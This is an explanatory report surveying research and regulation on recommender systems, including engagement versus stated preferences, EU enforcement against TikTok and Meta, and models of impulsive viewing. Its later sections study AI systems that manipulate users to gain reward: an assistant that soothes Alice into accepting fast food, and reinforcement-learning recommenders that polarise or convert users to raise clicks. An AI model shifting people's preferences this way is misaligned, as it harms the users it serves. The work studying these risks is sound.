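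People's strong preference for chronological feeds needn't conflict with the finding that Twitter users, rating actual posts, slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. The samples and years differ, and someone may like most of what an algorithm picks but still object to having it choose, or worry about missing a friend's post. Ratings of individual posts don't capture these concerns, or how many posts people want to see. Nadia could want to watch any one of forty clips without wanting to watch all of them.

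The feed people use is not clear evidence of what they want either. Three-quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment began on the algorithmic feed, but that was X's default, and users had to deliberately choose the other one.

The more familiar worry is that people tell researchers what sounds respectable. Kim and colleagues used imaginary users partly to reduce this bias. It could also have inflated the finding about political posts on Twitter, if participants were embarrassed to admit that they wanted the angry ones. But the same participants readily asked for posts attacking the other side, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to look high-minded. Their answers were probably fairly honest, at least about politics. None of these surveys tested whether participants would give the same answers after a month's reflection.

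### Where personalisation helps

Online shops offer better evidence that recommenders benefit their users. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly and colleagues) reports a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer showed some shoppers personalised rankings and others a uniform list of bestsellers. Shoppers who got the personalised rankings searched more and bought more.

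More purchases might only mean that the retailer had become better at pushing whatever earned it the most. Donnelly and colleagues therefore modelled how customers search and how the retailer ranks products, and used the model to work out what the retailer was maximising. The retailer put some weight on profit, but personalisation still substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to shoppers and what they pay for it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* adds that the gains were uneven across consumers. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that serving customers may benefit a retailer in the long run because they come back.

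A bestseller list is a more demanding baseline than a random list, since bestsellers already appeal to many shoppers. But consumer surplus is estimated from behaviour, so someone who buys a lamp on impulse and regrets it is counted as having gained. Returns provide a partial check, because people who send a lamp back have usually had second thoughts. In Korganbekova's study of the furniture retailer Wayfair, personalised rankings led to 10% fewer returns than bestseller lists did, according to Singular's *Ad monetization*.

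The share of the benefit that reaches shoppers varies. In *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers*, Wan, Kumar and Li (2020) ran a field experiment in which recommendations created a surplus worth 3.8% of sales. The retailer kept two-thirds of it, and consumers got the rest through lower prices. Kaye estimated that personalisation would be worth 2.3% of hotel booking revenue to consumers if prices stayed the same. But once hotels adjusted their prices, their profits rose by 4.9%, bookings fell by 4.5% and overall welfare declined. Presumably a hotel can charge more when the platform shows it mainly to people who already like that sort of hotel.

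None of this transfers easily to a social feed, where viewers spend a few seconds at a time and can't get them back. Shoppers have to spend money before a shop records a purchase, and they can often return the item.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

Regulators have begun to treat the difference between what people watch and what they ask for as a legal matter. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces the act against them, issued several preliminary findings in 2026.

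The first, on 6 February, concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalised recommender system", according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The Commission alleges that TikTok did not properly assess how these features could harm users' physical and mental health. It warned of an "autopilot mode" that weakens self-control, according to PocketGamer.biz's *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*. It also considered TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. The changes it wants include real screen-time breaks, an end to infinite scroll and an adapted recommender, according to Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false"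 and said it would challenge them, as Daher (2026) reports in *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*.

In July the European Commission issued preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook. It also said that TikTok should stop recommending minors' posts to other users through "For You", the app's main video feed.

The November findings bear most directly on stated preferences. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the recommender supplies. TikTok has a "not interested" button for such cases, but Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's view that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit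 requests to see less of something. If a teenager presses the button on one dieting video and then watches the next to the end, the recommender may keep supplying them.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be a drastic change for a video service because many of its users rarely press anything. X already heavily penalises posts it predicts a user will mark "not interested", which shows that a platform can do this but doesn't establish that X's users get what they ask for.

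TikTok rejects these findings too. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. An experiment could largely resolve this factual disagreement. TikTok could have one group of users press the button on a given kind of video and another group only skip those videos, then compare how many of them each group receives afterward.

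The findings are preliminary. TikTok can reply, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services before deciding. If it confirms the November findings, it can fine TikTok's provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

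## Why can behaviour mislead a platform that wants to please its users?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a benevolent platform, one whose only aim is its users' good, can make them worse off. It cannot observe how well off its users are, so it relies on what they do. The money TikTok earns from viewing time may therefore not fully explain what the Commission describes.

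They compare the platform to a party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host, who wants to please, refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

### A viewer in two minds

The model follows one person through a feed, item by item, and splits that person into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and responds only to the item on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead and compares the visit with other ways of spending the time. Four numbers describe what happens:

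- v is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of what the person could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once that interest ends, further items are worth nothing.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the person moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

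If v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, interest has a one in ten chance of ending after each item, so it lasts for ten items on average. Each item is worth 0.5 more than the alternative, for an average total gain of 5.

After that, the viewer would like to leave but can do so only when system 1 lets go. If p = 0.5, there is a 50% chance of one unwanted item, a 25% chance of a second, and so on, which adds up to one extra item on average. It costs the viewer 1 and brings nothing, so the whole visit is worth 4. In general:

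Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Now let the platform try more and more moreish content, with everything else unchanged:

| p | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 (five-sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (19 if the user came) | 0 (−4 if the user came) |

The platform observes only session length, shown in the middle column. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, sessions grow by more than a quarter while the user loses three-quarters of the benefit. Sessions are longest at 15 items, where the user gains nothing from coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with zero utility.

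At p = 0.9, a visit would be worth −4. System 2 controls the decision to open the app, so the user stops coming altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". A platform that had taken each longer session as a sign of a happier user would struggle to explain why the user left.

The model assumes, for simplicity, that the viewer's interest ends abruptly. When Kleinberg and colleagues let interest fade gradually instead, the pattern is similar, except that session length climbs in stretches broken by sudden drops. The drops occur because a viewer who expects to get stuck starts trying to leave earlier.

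### When longer sessions are good news

Sessions can also grow from 11 items to 14 while utility rises. If p stays at 0.5 and q increases from 0.9 to about 0.923, interest lasts for 13 items instead of 10, and utility rises from 4 to 5.5. A platform that measures only average session length cannot distinguish this change from the one that cut utility to 1.

Any selection of content has its own p, q and v. The *content manifold* is the set of combinations of these values that a platform could serve. The platform cannot observe the three numbers, only features such as the share of sports clips, so when it changes the feed, it does not know in which direction it is moving on the manifold. On a "salad" manifold, changes that lengthen sessions also make users better off, whereas on a "junk food" manifold they mostly make content more moreish.

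Many manifolds are a mixture, because content that grabs people is often content they value. Suppose that v starts at 1.5 when p = 0 and rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, average session length grows from 10 items to 11 and utility rises from 5 to 6. By p = 0.8, sessions average 14 items but utility has fallen to 4.2, so longer sessions have become a sign of lower utility.

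Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than some other available content, it must be more moreish than that content, or hold the viewer's interest for longer while being worth less per item, or both. The second can happen without any impulsiveness. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need to watch a long series of videos when one short video could have explained everything. With moreishness (p) at zero, raising lasting interest (q) from 0.9 to 0.95 and lowering value per item (v) from 1.5 to 1.2 doubles the session from 10 items to 20 and reduces its utility from 5 to 4.

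Engagement is a safe guide if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable per item. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, v stays within 0.01 of 1.5, and the sessions that are best for the user average ten items. If the platform then maximises engagement, the user loses at most about 0.28 per visit, compared with a benefit of around 5. These conditions are hard to meet on a platform that hosts content as different as piano lessons and footage of road accidents.

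### Telling chips from salad

Session length can't show whether users are satisfied, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey users and check whether the changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. This requires far fewer answers than ranking every post by survey.

The platform has to compare versions of the feed, because comparing long and short sessions within one version can mislead. In the example with p = 0.8, a session of 10 items is worth about −0.3 on average, and one of 30 items is worth about 4.4. Someone who stays for 30 items has probably found a lot that interests them. A platform that compared only long and short sessions would find that users got the most from the longest ones, and would miss that making the feed more moreish had cut the average value of a session from 4 to 1.

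The platform can also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the example they want 10 items and watch 14. The overrun of 4 equals p/(1 − p), so the platform can work out that p is 0.8. Minimising this regretted time would be a poor objective, however, because people who have quit the platform have none.

The number of visitors is informative too. Suppose a second user has slightly better things to do, so that W is 1.1 instead of 1. A visit is then worth 2.9 when p is 0.5 and −0.4 when p is 0.8. The more moreish feed drives this user away, while the first user stays for longer. Average session length among those who still come would look excellent, but an A/B test that also counted visitors would reveal the loss. This is an argument for judging a feed by retention, and some researchers train recommenders on return visits for similar reasons. But retention is a blunt measure, because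 the first user keeps coming until the benefit has fallen to zero.

### Autoplay, breaks and longer menus

Autoplay raises p because it removes a moment when the viewer might have decided to stop. A platform can use this effect to compare types of content. If turning on autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish, and the platform should be more cautious about treating time spent on it as approval. That conclusion depends on an assumption about how autoplay affects people, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption cannot come from the data alone.

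The European Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default on Facebook and Instagram and to make its recommenders less focused on engagement, according to Republic World's *Meta Asked to Turn Off Infinite Scroll, Autoplay by Default*. In the model, switching autoplay off can only help users, since it lowers p and changes nothing else. But the model leaves out convenience. Someone following a cookery course with wet hands may be glad when the next lesson starts by itself.

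Breaks are harder to judge because they use up time. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with low moreishness and low value that does nothing to satisfy the viewer's interest, and they show that a mix of items has the average of their p, q and v. Suppose one item in ten, on average, is a break as long as a video, with p and v at 0 and q at 1. If p was 0.8 beforehand, the breaks raise utility from 1 to about 1.3. If p was 0.5, they lower it from 4 to about 3.1. Compulsory breaks of that length would therefore help users of a very moreish feed and annoy everybody else. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, that suggests the feed is very moreish.

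A platform also has to decide how many videos to suggest at once. More suggestions give system 2 a better choice, but each one might also draw in system 1. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36% with two suggestions and 83% with eight. Maximising engagement therefore tends to produce more suggestions than would be best for users, though not always, because viewers who fear being drawn in can become choosier about staying.

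### The student and the gambler

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, start from the same conflict but ask which item people choose, where Kleinberg and colleagues ask how long they stay. In their model each option has an "enrichment", its real value to the user, and a "temptation", its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

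Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower λ means a more impulsive user. The options always include something outside the platform. Anwar and colleagues give the examples of a student who should be revising and a person who would otherwise gamble online. With invented numbers and λ = 0.25, their options might look like this:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
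|---|---|---|---|
| Revising for an exam | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Gambling online | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Talk on language models | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| *MythBusters*, a popular science show | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

If the platform offers the student only the talk, the student goes back to revising and gets 8, but if it offers *MythBusters*, the student watches that and gets 4. Offering the gambler the talk is useless, because the gambler finds gambling more tempting. *MythBusters* is the best offer for the gambler, since it is tempting enough to be chosen over gambling and still worth something. Adding cat videos to either person's list does harm, because both would choose them and get 1. In a standard model, an extra suggestion can't hurt, since the user can ignore it.

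This is why ranking by quality alone also fails. One of the paper's authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a nearly four-hour film, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The author later watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best policy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for what the user might do instead, which sometimes means recommending nothing tempting. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* simulates a travel recommender that can withhold a suggestion unless the outing is likely enough to be worth the journey.

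To apply the policy, a platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation separately. Anwar and colleagues assume that people weigh enrichment more heavily when they rate an item than when they choose it, so the platform can estimate both by using ratings and choices together. The platform would also have to survey users about what they do elsewhere.

In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, the policy beat ranking by clicks, by ratings, by temptation and by enrichment. When the alternatives off the platform were tempting but worth little, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept users away from something worse. The researchers also tested the policy with real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but they had to simulate the clicks and assume that temptation does not affect ratings. Because the artificial users were programmed to follow the model, these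 tests cannot show that real people behave as it assumes. Anwar and colleagues also think the model fits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where people consume a post almost as soon as it appears.

### People who asked for a lock

The best experimental evidence that people use their phones against their own plans comes from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

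Randomly chosen participants could use the app to set themselves daily limits. A new limit took effect the next day, and most participants could not override it at once. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. A tool that only removes options would be worth nothing to them if behaviour always revealed what people wanted.

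A separate randomised group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, meaning that using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. Each lapse of self-control therefore leads to further use later. With habits included, they estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

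The 22-minute figure was measured directly, while the 48-minute figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers studied in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideals. A feature hidden in a settings menu would probably have had a smaller effect.

People also differed a great deal. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief published five years later, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. Using a single value of p for everyone would therefore be badly wrong, and a single rule about breaks would suit some users much better than others.

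The overall share of unwanted use is close to the 29% in the worked example, where 4 of the 14 items at p = 0.8 are overrun. The estimated damage is much smaller than in the example, where the overrun wipes out four-fifths of the benefit of the visit. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at roughly $20 billion a year for all American social media users, while estimates of the value that users get from a single platform run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Much of the difference probably comes from how the models value excess use. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that an item is worthless once interest has ended, whereas in the model of Allcott and colleagues, value declines gradually, so the first minutes past the ideal stopping point are only slightly worse than doing something else.

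Cutting back had modest effects on well-being. The paid group's overall score rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people found it easier to concentrate. Neither group became significantly happier or more satisfied with life.

These results don't show that recommenders caused the overuse, because the experiment changed how long people could use apps, not what the apps showed them, and one of the six categories was web browsers. To test whether a ranking change increased p, researchers would have to randomise the ranking and see whether people asked for tighter limits. Allcott and colleagues propose a similar test for design features. A feature is addictive if it makes people want to restrict their future use, and merely entertaining if it makes them want to allow themselves more. They call for more research on the distinction.

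### Should system 2 have the last word?

Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, a perspective they adopt with little argument. The enjoyment system 1 gets from an item therefore adds nothing to utility, and the results depend heavily on this choice. If each overrun item gave pleasure worth 0.75, it would lower the viewer's utility by 0.25 instead of 1. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 would then reduce utility from 4.75 to 4, instead of from 4 to 1.

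System 2's value, v, can include fun. If someone calmly decides to watch an hour of silly videos, the model counts that hour in full. It discounts a second hour that the person had not wanted.

The evidence on limits gives some support for favouring system 2's preferences. People set the limits freely, kept them for weeks when they could have removed them, and afterwards reported that their screen time was closer to their ideal. This is more persuasive than a single survey answer, which might only reflect what sounds respectable. But these judgements are still made away from the moment of use, and someone who plans a strict week on Sunday may underestimate how much they will need to relax on Thursday.

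Anwar and colleagues describe the issue as a choice of which self to serve, and suggest letting users choose at the start between the paper's recommender and an engagement-based one. They expect users to choose the paper's recommender every time, because the self that looks ahead would be deciding. But that outcome depends on when users are asked. The same user, asked at midnight halfway through a series, might choose the engagement-based recommender.

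The two systems are also probably less separate than they are in the model. Kleinberg and colleagues have them take turns, with whichever is in charge deciding alone, while Anwar and colleagues treat every choice as a blend of the two. Habits make the systems even harder to separate, because acting on impulse for an hour today can change how much a person wants tomorrow, even on reflection.

The limits experiment also varied how long participants had to wait to extend a limit once they reached it, which could help show when control passes from one system to the other. Some could extend it immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, a two-minute wait should be enough for people to act on their considered preference. Allcott and colleagues are studying these differences in separate work with Peter Maxted and Carl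 Meyer. Apple's and Google's built-in tools mostly let users override a limit at once, when temptation is strongest.

The most doubtful assumption may be that system 2 decides whether to open the app and accurately forecasts what will happen next. More than 70% of participants said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, which does not seem like a deliberate choice. Participants who had neither limits nor payments also underestimated their future use by about 4% on average, even when they had just been reminded of their recent use.

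That error is small, but errors of this kind remove the model's safeguard, which is that users leave when visits make them worse off. Suppose p is really 0.9 and the user believes it is 0.8. The user expects a visit to be worth 1, gets −4 on average, and keeps coming. Retention stays high at a level of moreishness that should have driven the user away. The same problem affects the finding that people with engagement-ranked feeds return more often. If system 2 makes the decision to return, their return is good evidence that those feeds serve them better, even though Twitter's users stated hardly any preference for its algorithm's choices. But if people return out of habit or because of a notification, their return, like the empty bowl of chips, doesn't show that they are better off.

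## What if recommendations change what people want?

The viewer in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has the same tastes on every visit. Real tastes are less stable, and recommendations may be one cause of change. A change caused by a recommender is an induced preference shift. If such shifts are common, "serve the user's preferences" is ambiguous. It could mean the preferences the user has now, those the user will have after a year of recommendations, or those the user would have had after a year without recommendations.

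*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her eventual satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

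### How changing the user can pay

Suppose someone opens an app twice and sees one video each time. The recommender can show a cookery video, which this user has a 0.5 chance of clicking on, or a conspiracy video, for which the chance is 0.3. But seeing one conspiracy video raises the chance of clicking on the next to 0.8. If click probabilities measure how much the user wants each video, the two plans compare like this:

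| Tastes used to judge both visits | Cookery twice | Conspiracy twice |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Those at the time of each visit | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |
| Those at the end | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |

A platform observes the middle row when it counts clicks. A recommender that maximises clicks on the current visit shows cookery both times. One that maximises total clicks over both visits shows conspiracy videos, giving up 0.2 clicks now for 0.3 later. This can happen without any engineer intending it. By the end the user prefers conspiracy videos, so they would probably rate the recommender well in a satisfaction survey.

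Some tastes are also easier to satisfy than others. The forum post *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* describes a hypothetical cooking AI that persuades its owner to always order toast instead of cake, which is harder to make. Similarly, a platform may have more videos for one taste than for another, or its users with strong tastes may click more than those with mild ones.

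Platforms have good reasons to look beyond the next click. Clickbait attracts clicks but erodes users' trust over time, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding it was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer time horizons. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns which sequences earn the most total reward. But software trained this way can also learn to change what users want, if doing so increases the total reward.

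### Incentives that stay hidden until training changes

A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can score higher by getting better at prediction or by ending up with more predictable users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data. On a news site, for example, readers' interests might change, or the readers who are hardest to predict might leave.

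An incentive is called hidden if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Training on immediate clicks can hide the incentive to change users, because the training does not connect a recommendation with its effect on the later audience.

To find out what might reveal such an incentive, the researchers built a game in which a program either cooperates or defects in each round. A program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A program trained only on the current round should therefore defect, and with the simplest training it almost always did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations the programs often learned to cooperate, even though each one's training counted only the current round, because those that happened to cooperate had collected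 more points by the time the worst were replaced.

Krueger and colleagues tried the same selection on a simulated news site, where seeing a story always increases a reader's interest in its topic and readers who dislike the top story visit less. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster and further. Moving the programs between separate copies of their environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made, largely solved the problem in the game but not on the news site. The researchers built the changes in interests and readership into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can amplify them.

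A/B testing is also a form of selection, so it could favour versions that change users even if each recommender optimises only for the next click. A two-week test would favour only versions that change users fairly quickly.

### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, asked whether reinforcement learning would discover on its own how to change users. They call user tampering "learnable" if a recommender can alter users' tastes and would get more reward by doing so. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if it would ever choose differently from the same system trained in an imaginary world where recommendations had no effect on tastes.

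In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on any other post. Each post from the opposing side raises a user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on a finding by Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

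The recommender used roughly the first quarter of each session to infer which side the user was on. In the second quarter it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session it returned to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist user, whom this strategy could not affect, got centrist posts.

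Tampering with the user's preferences could increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average from the strong left user. If showing ten right-wing posts first raised that user's chance of clicking a left-wing post from 0.4 to 0.75, the ten would get one click and the next 20 left-wing posts would get 15, for a total of 16. Training produced the tampering every time, but it brought little extra reward. A crude rule that picked sources at random for ten posts and then stuck with the most successful one got about as much reward as the trained recommender.

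Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is far simpler than a real platform. The simulated users also never resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their existing tastes, and they would presumably be harder for a recommender to polarise.

### Forecasting the shift and penalising it

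A platform that could forecast these shifts could reject the worst recommenders before launch. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this. The platform trains a model on records of what it showed people and what they chose, to infer how their preferences changed over time. It then tests a new recommender on simulated users who behave as the model predicts.

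It also needs a way to identify bad shifts. The researchers name two courses that they consider fairly safe, rather than defining which shifts are bad. Preferences either stay where they started or develop as they would under random recommendations, which the researchers call "natural" shifts. The penalised recommender is rewarded for engagement and for choosing items that the user would have valued under each of the safe courses.

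The researchers tested this on artificial users, with these results:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by "natural" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Long-run, with the penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by changing users' preferences until they liked what it offered, even though they would have got nothing from it before. Even the recommender that optimized only for immediate engagement shifted their preferences in the same direction, though less far.

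The penalised recommender's high total is unsurprising, since the researchers trained it to maximise that total. A version trained only on the model's simulated users scored 15.5 when tested on the "real" artificial ones, which is more encouraging. But the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers call this loss slight, but few platforms would agree. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and the method needs an accurate account of how people's preferences lead to choices, which nobody has for real users.

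### Eight objectives and their faults

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues asked whether any objective could handle changing preferences properly. They describe a person as a set of possible selves, each with its own reward function, a rule that scores the system's actions. The reward functions are "influenceable" because those actions help determine which self is present.

Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy videos. The first one he is shown scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom every further video scores +100. The total is zero after two videos and +100 after three, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

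Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| What the system maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Each reaction, scored by the self present at the time | Converting Bob pays after three videos |
| Everything, scored by the final self | Converting Bob pays at once, because only the convert's opinion counts |
| Everything, scored by the starting self | If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
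| Everything, scored by the selves that would have existed without the system | The system can't help people improve on the course they were already on, and may still influence them badly |
| Each reaction as it occurs, with a ban on altering how the person would have changed anyway | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |
| The immediate reaction only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
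| Everything, scored by one "correct" self | Somebody has to decide which self is correct |
| Only what every possible self finds at least as good as having no system | For Bob, this again means doing nothing |

Serving the starting self can also change a person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his starting self would make him a poet, and so turn him into someone who hates being one. The objectives based on "natural" or "correct" selves can go wrong in the same way.

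The answer in Bob's example seems obvious because of the story attached to the numbers. The same numbers would fit a teenager who can't stand opera but would come to love it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either do very little or make difficult judgements about which influences are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another without a theory of changing selves.

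### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

None of this work involved real users. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that simulations can explore hypothetical effects but their results depend on their assumptions, while online experiments observe real behaviour, but usually only for a short time.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,883 Americans for four such experiments, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In the first three, participants used a copy of YouTube's interface, starting with a video about gun control or the minimum wage. They then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. For one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The other group got two from each side. Participants answered questions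 about the policy a week before watching and again immediately afterwards. They watched for 23 minutes on average.

The slant changed what people watched but barely moved their opinions. Among liberals, the share of chosen videos that were liberal was 6 percentage points higher with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones. Among conservatives, it was 12 points lower. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slant had a significant effect in only two groups, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The researchers calculated that a shift of 0.04 would mean 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question.

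The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or did not, and the difference had no detectable effect on their opinions. YouTube's real recommendations did not grow more extreme, and after an extreme video they tended to be slightly more moderate.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a slanted feed quickly radicalises most of its viewers, because the first three experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04. They cannot show what months of viewing would do. A shift of 0.005 per session would be too small for such a study to detect, but it would matter a great deal if it accumulated every week for a year, and not at all if it faded overnight. Liu and colleagues also could not rule out effects on a small, susceptible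 minority. Their recommendations followed a fixed mix, so the experiments did not test a recommender that could learn how to change each viewer.

Longer studies have had mixed results. In the seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, turning the algorithm on shifted people's political opinions to the right and led them to follow different accounts, which is closer to a lasting change in tastes. But Liu and colleagues cite a study by Haroon and colleagues that followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led users to watch more balanced news and had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

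The tone of posts may matter more than which side they take. During the 2024 US election, researchers re-ranked people's feeds on X to show more or less hostility towards political opponents. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people shown more hostile posts felt angrier and sadder, while those shown fewer spent less time on the platform. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre concluded that changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect, but changing the ideological mix often does little. This experiment was also short and took place at the height of a campaign.

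Most of these studies asked about political opinions, while the simulations concern what people click on. Someone could come to want angry videos about the minimum wage without changing their mind about it. Some evidence also suggests that telling people what they like can influence them. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites an experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered the preferences participants had just reported. Many participants then changed their views to match. A row of videos headed "because you like true crime" might have a similar effect, though the experiment did not involve a recommender.

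### When is a change acceptable?

Schools are supposed to change their pupils' tastes, and books, friends and newspapers also change what people want, so a recommender does nothing wrong merely by changing someone's tastes. Krueger and colleagues say they do not want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence, and Carroll and colleagues point out that people use educational assistants and therapy chatbots partly in order to change. The problem, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), is that altering someone's mental state may count as persuasion or nudging, or as manipulation or coercion.

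Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing a person's preferences without permission and at the expense of that person's autonomy. They do not think it has to be secret, since people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works.

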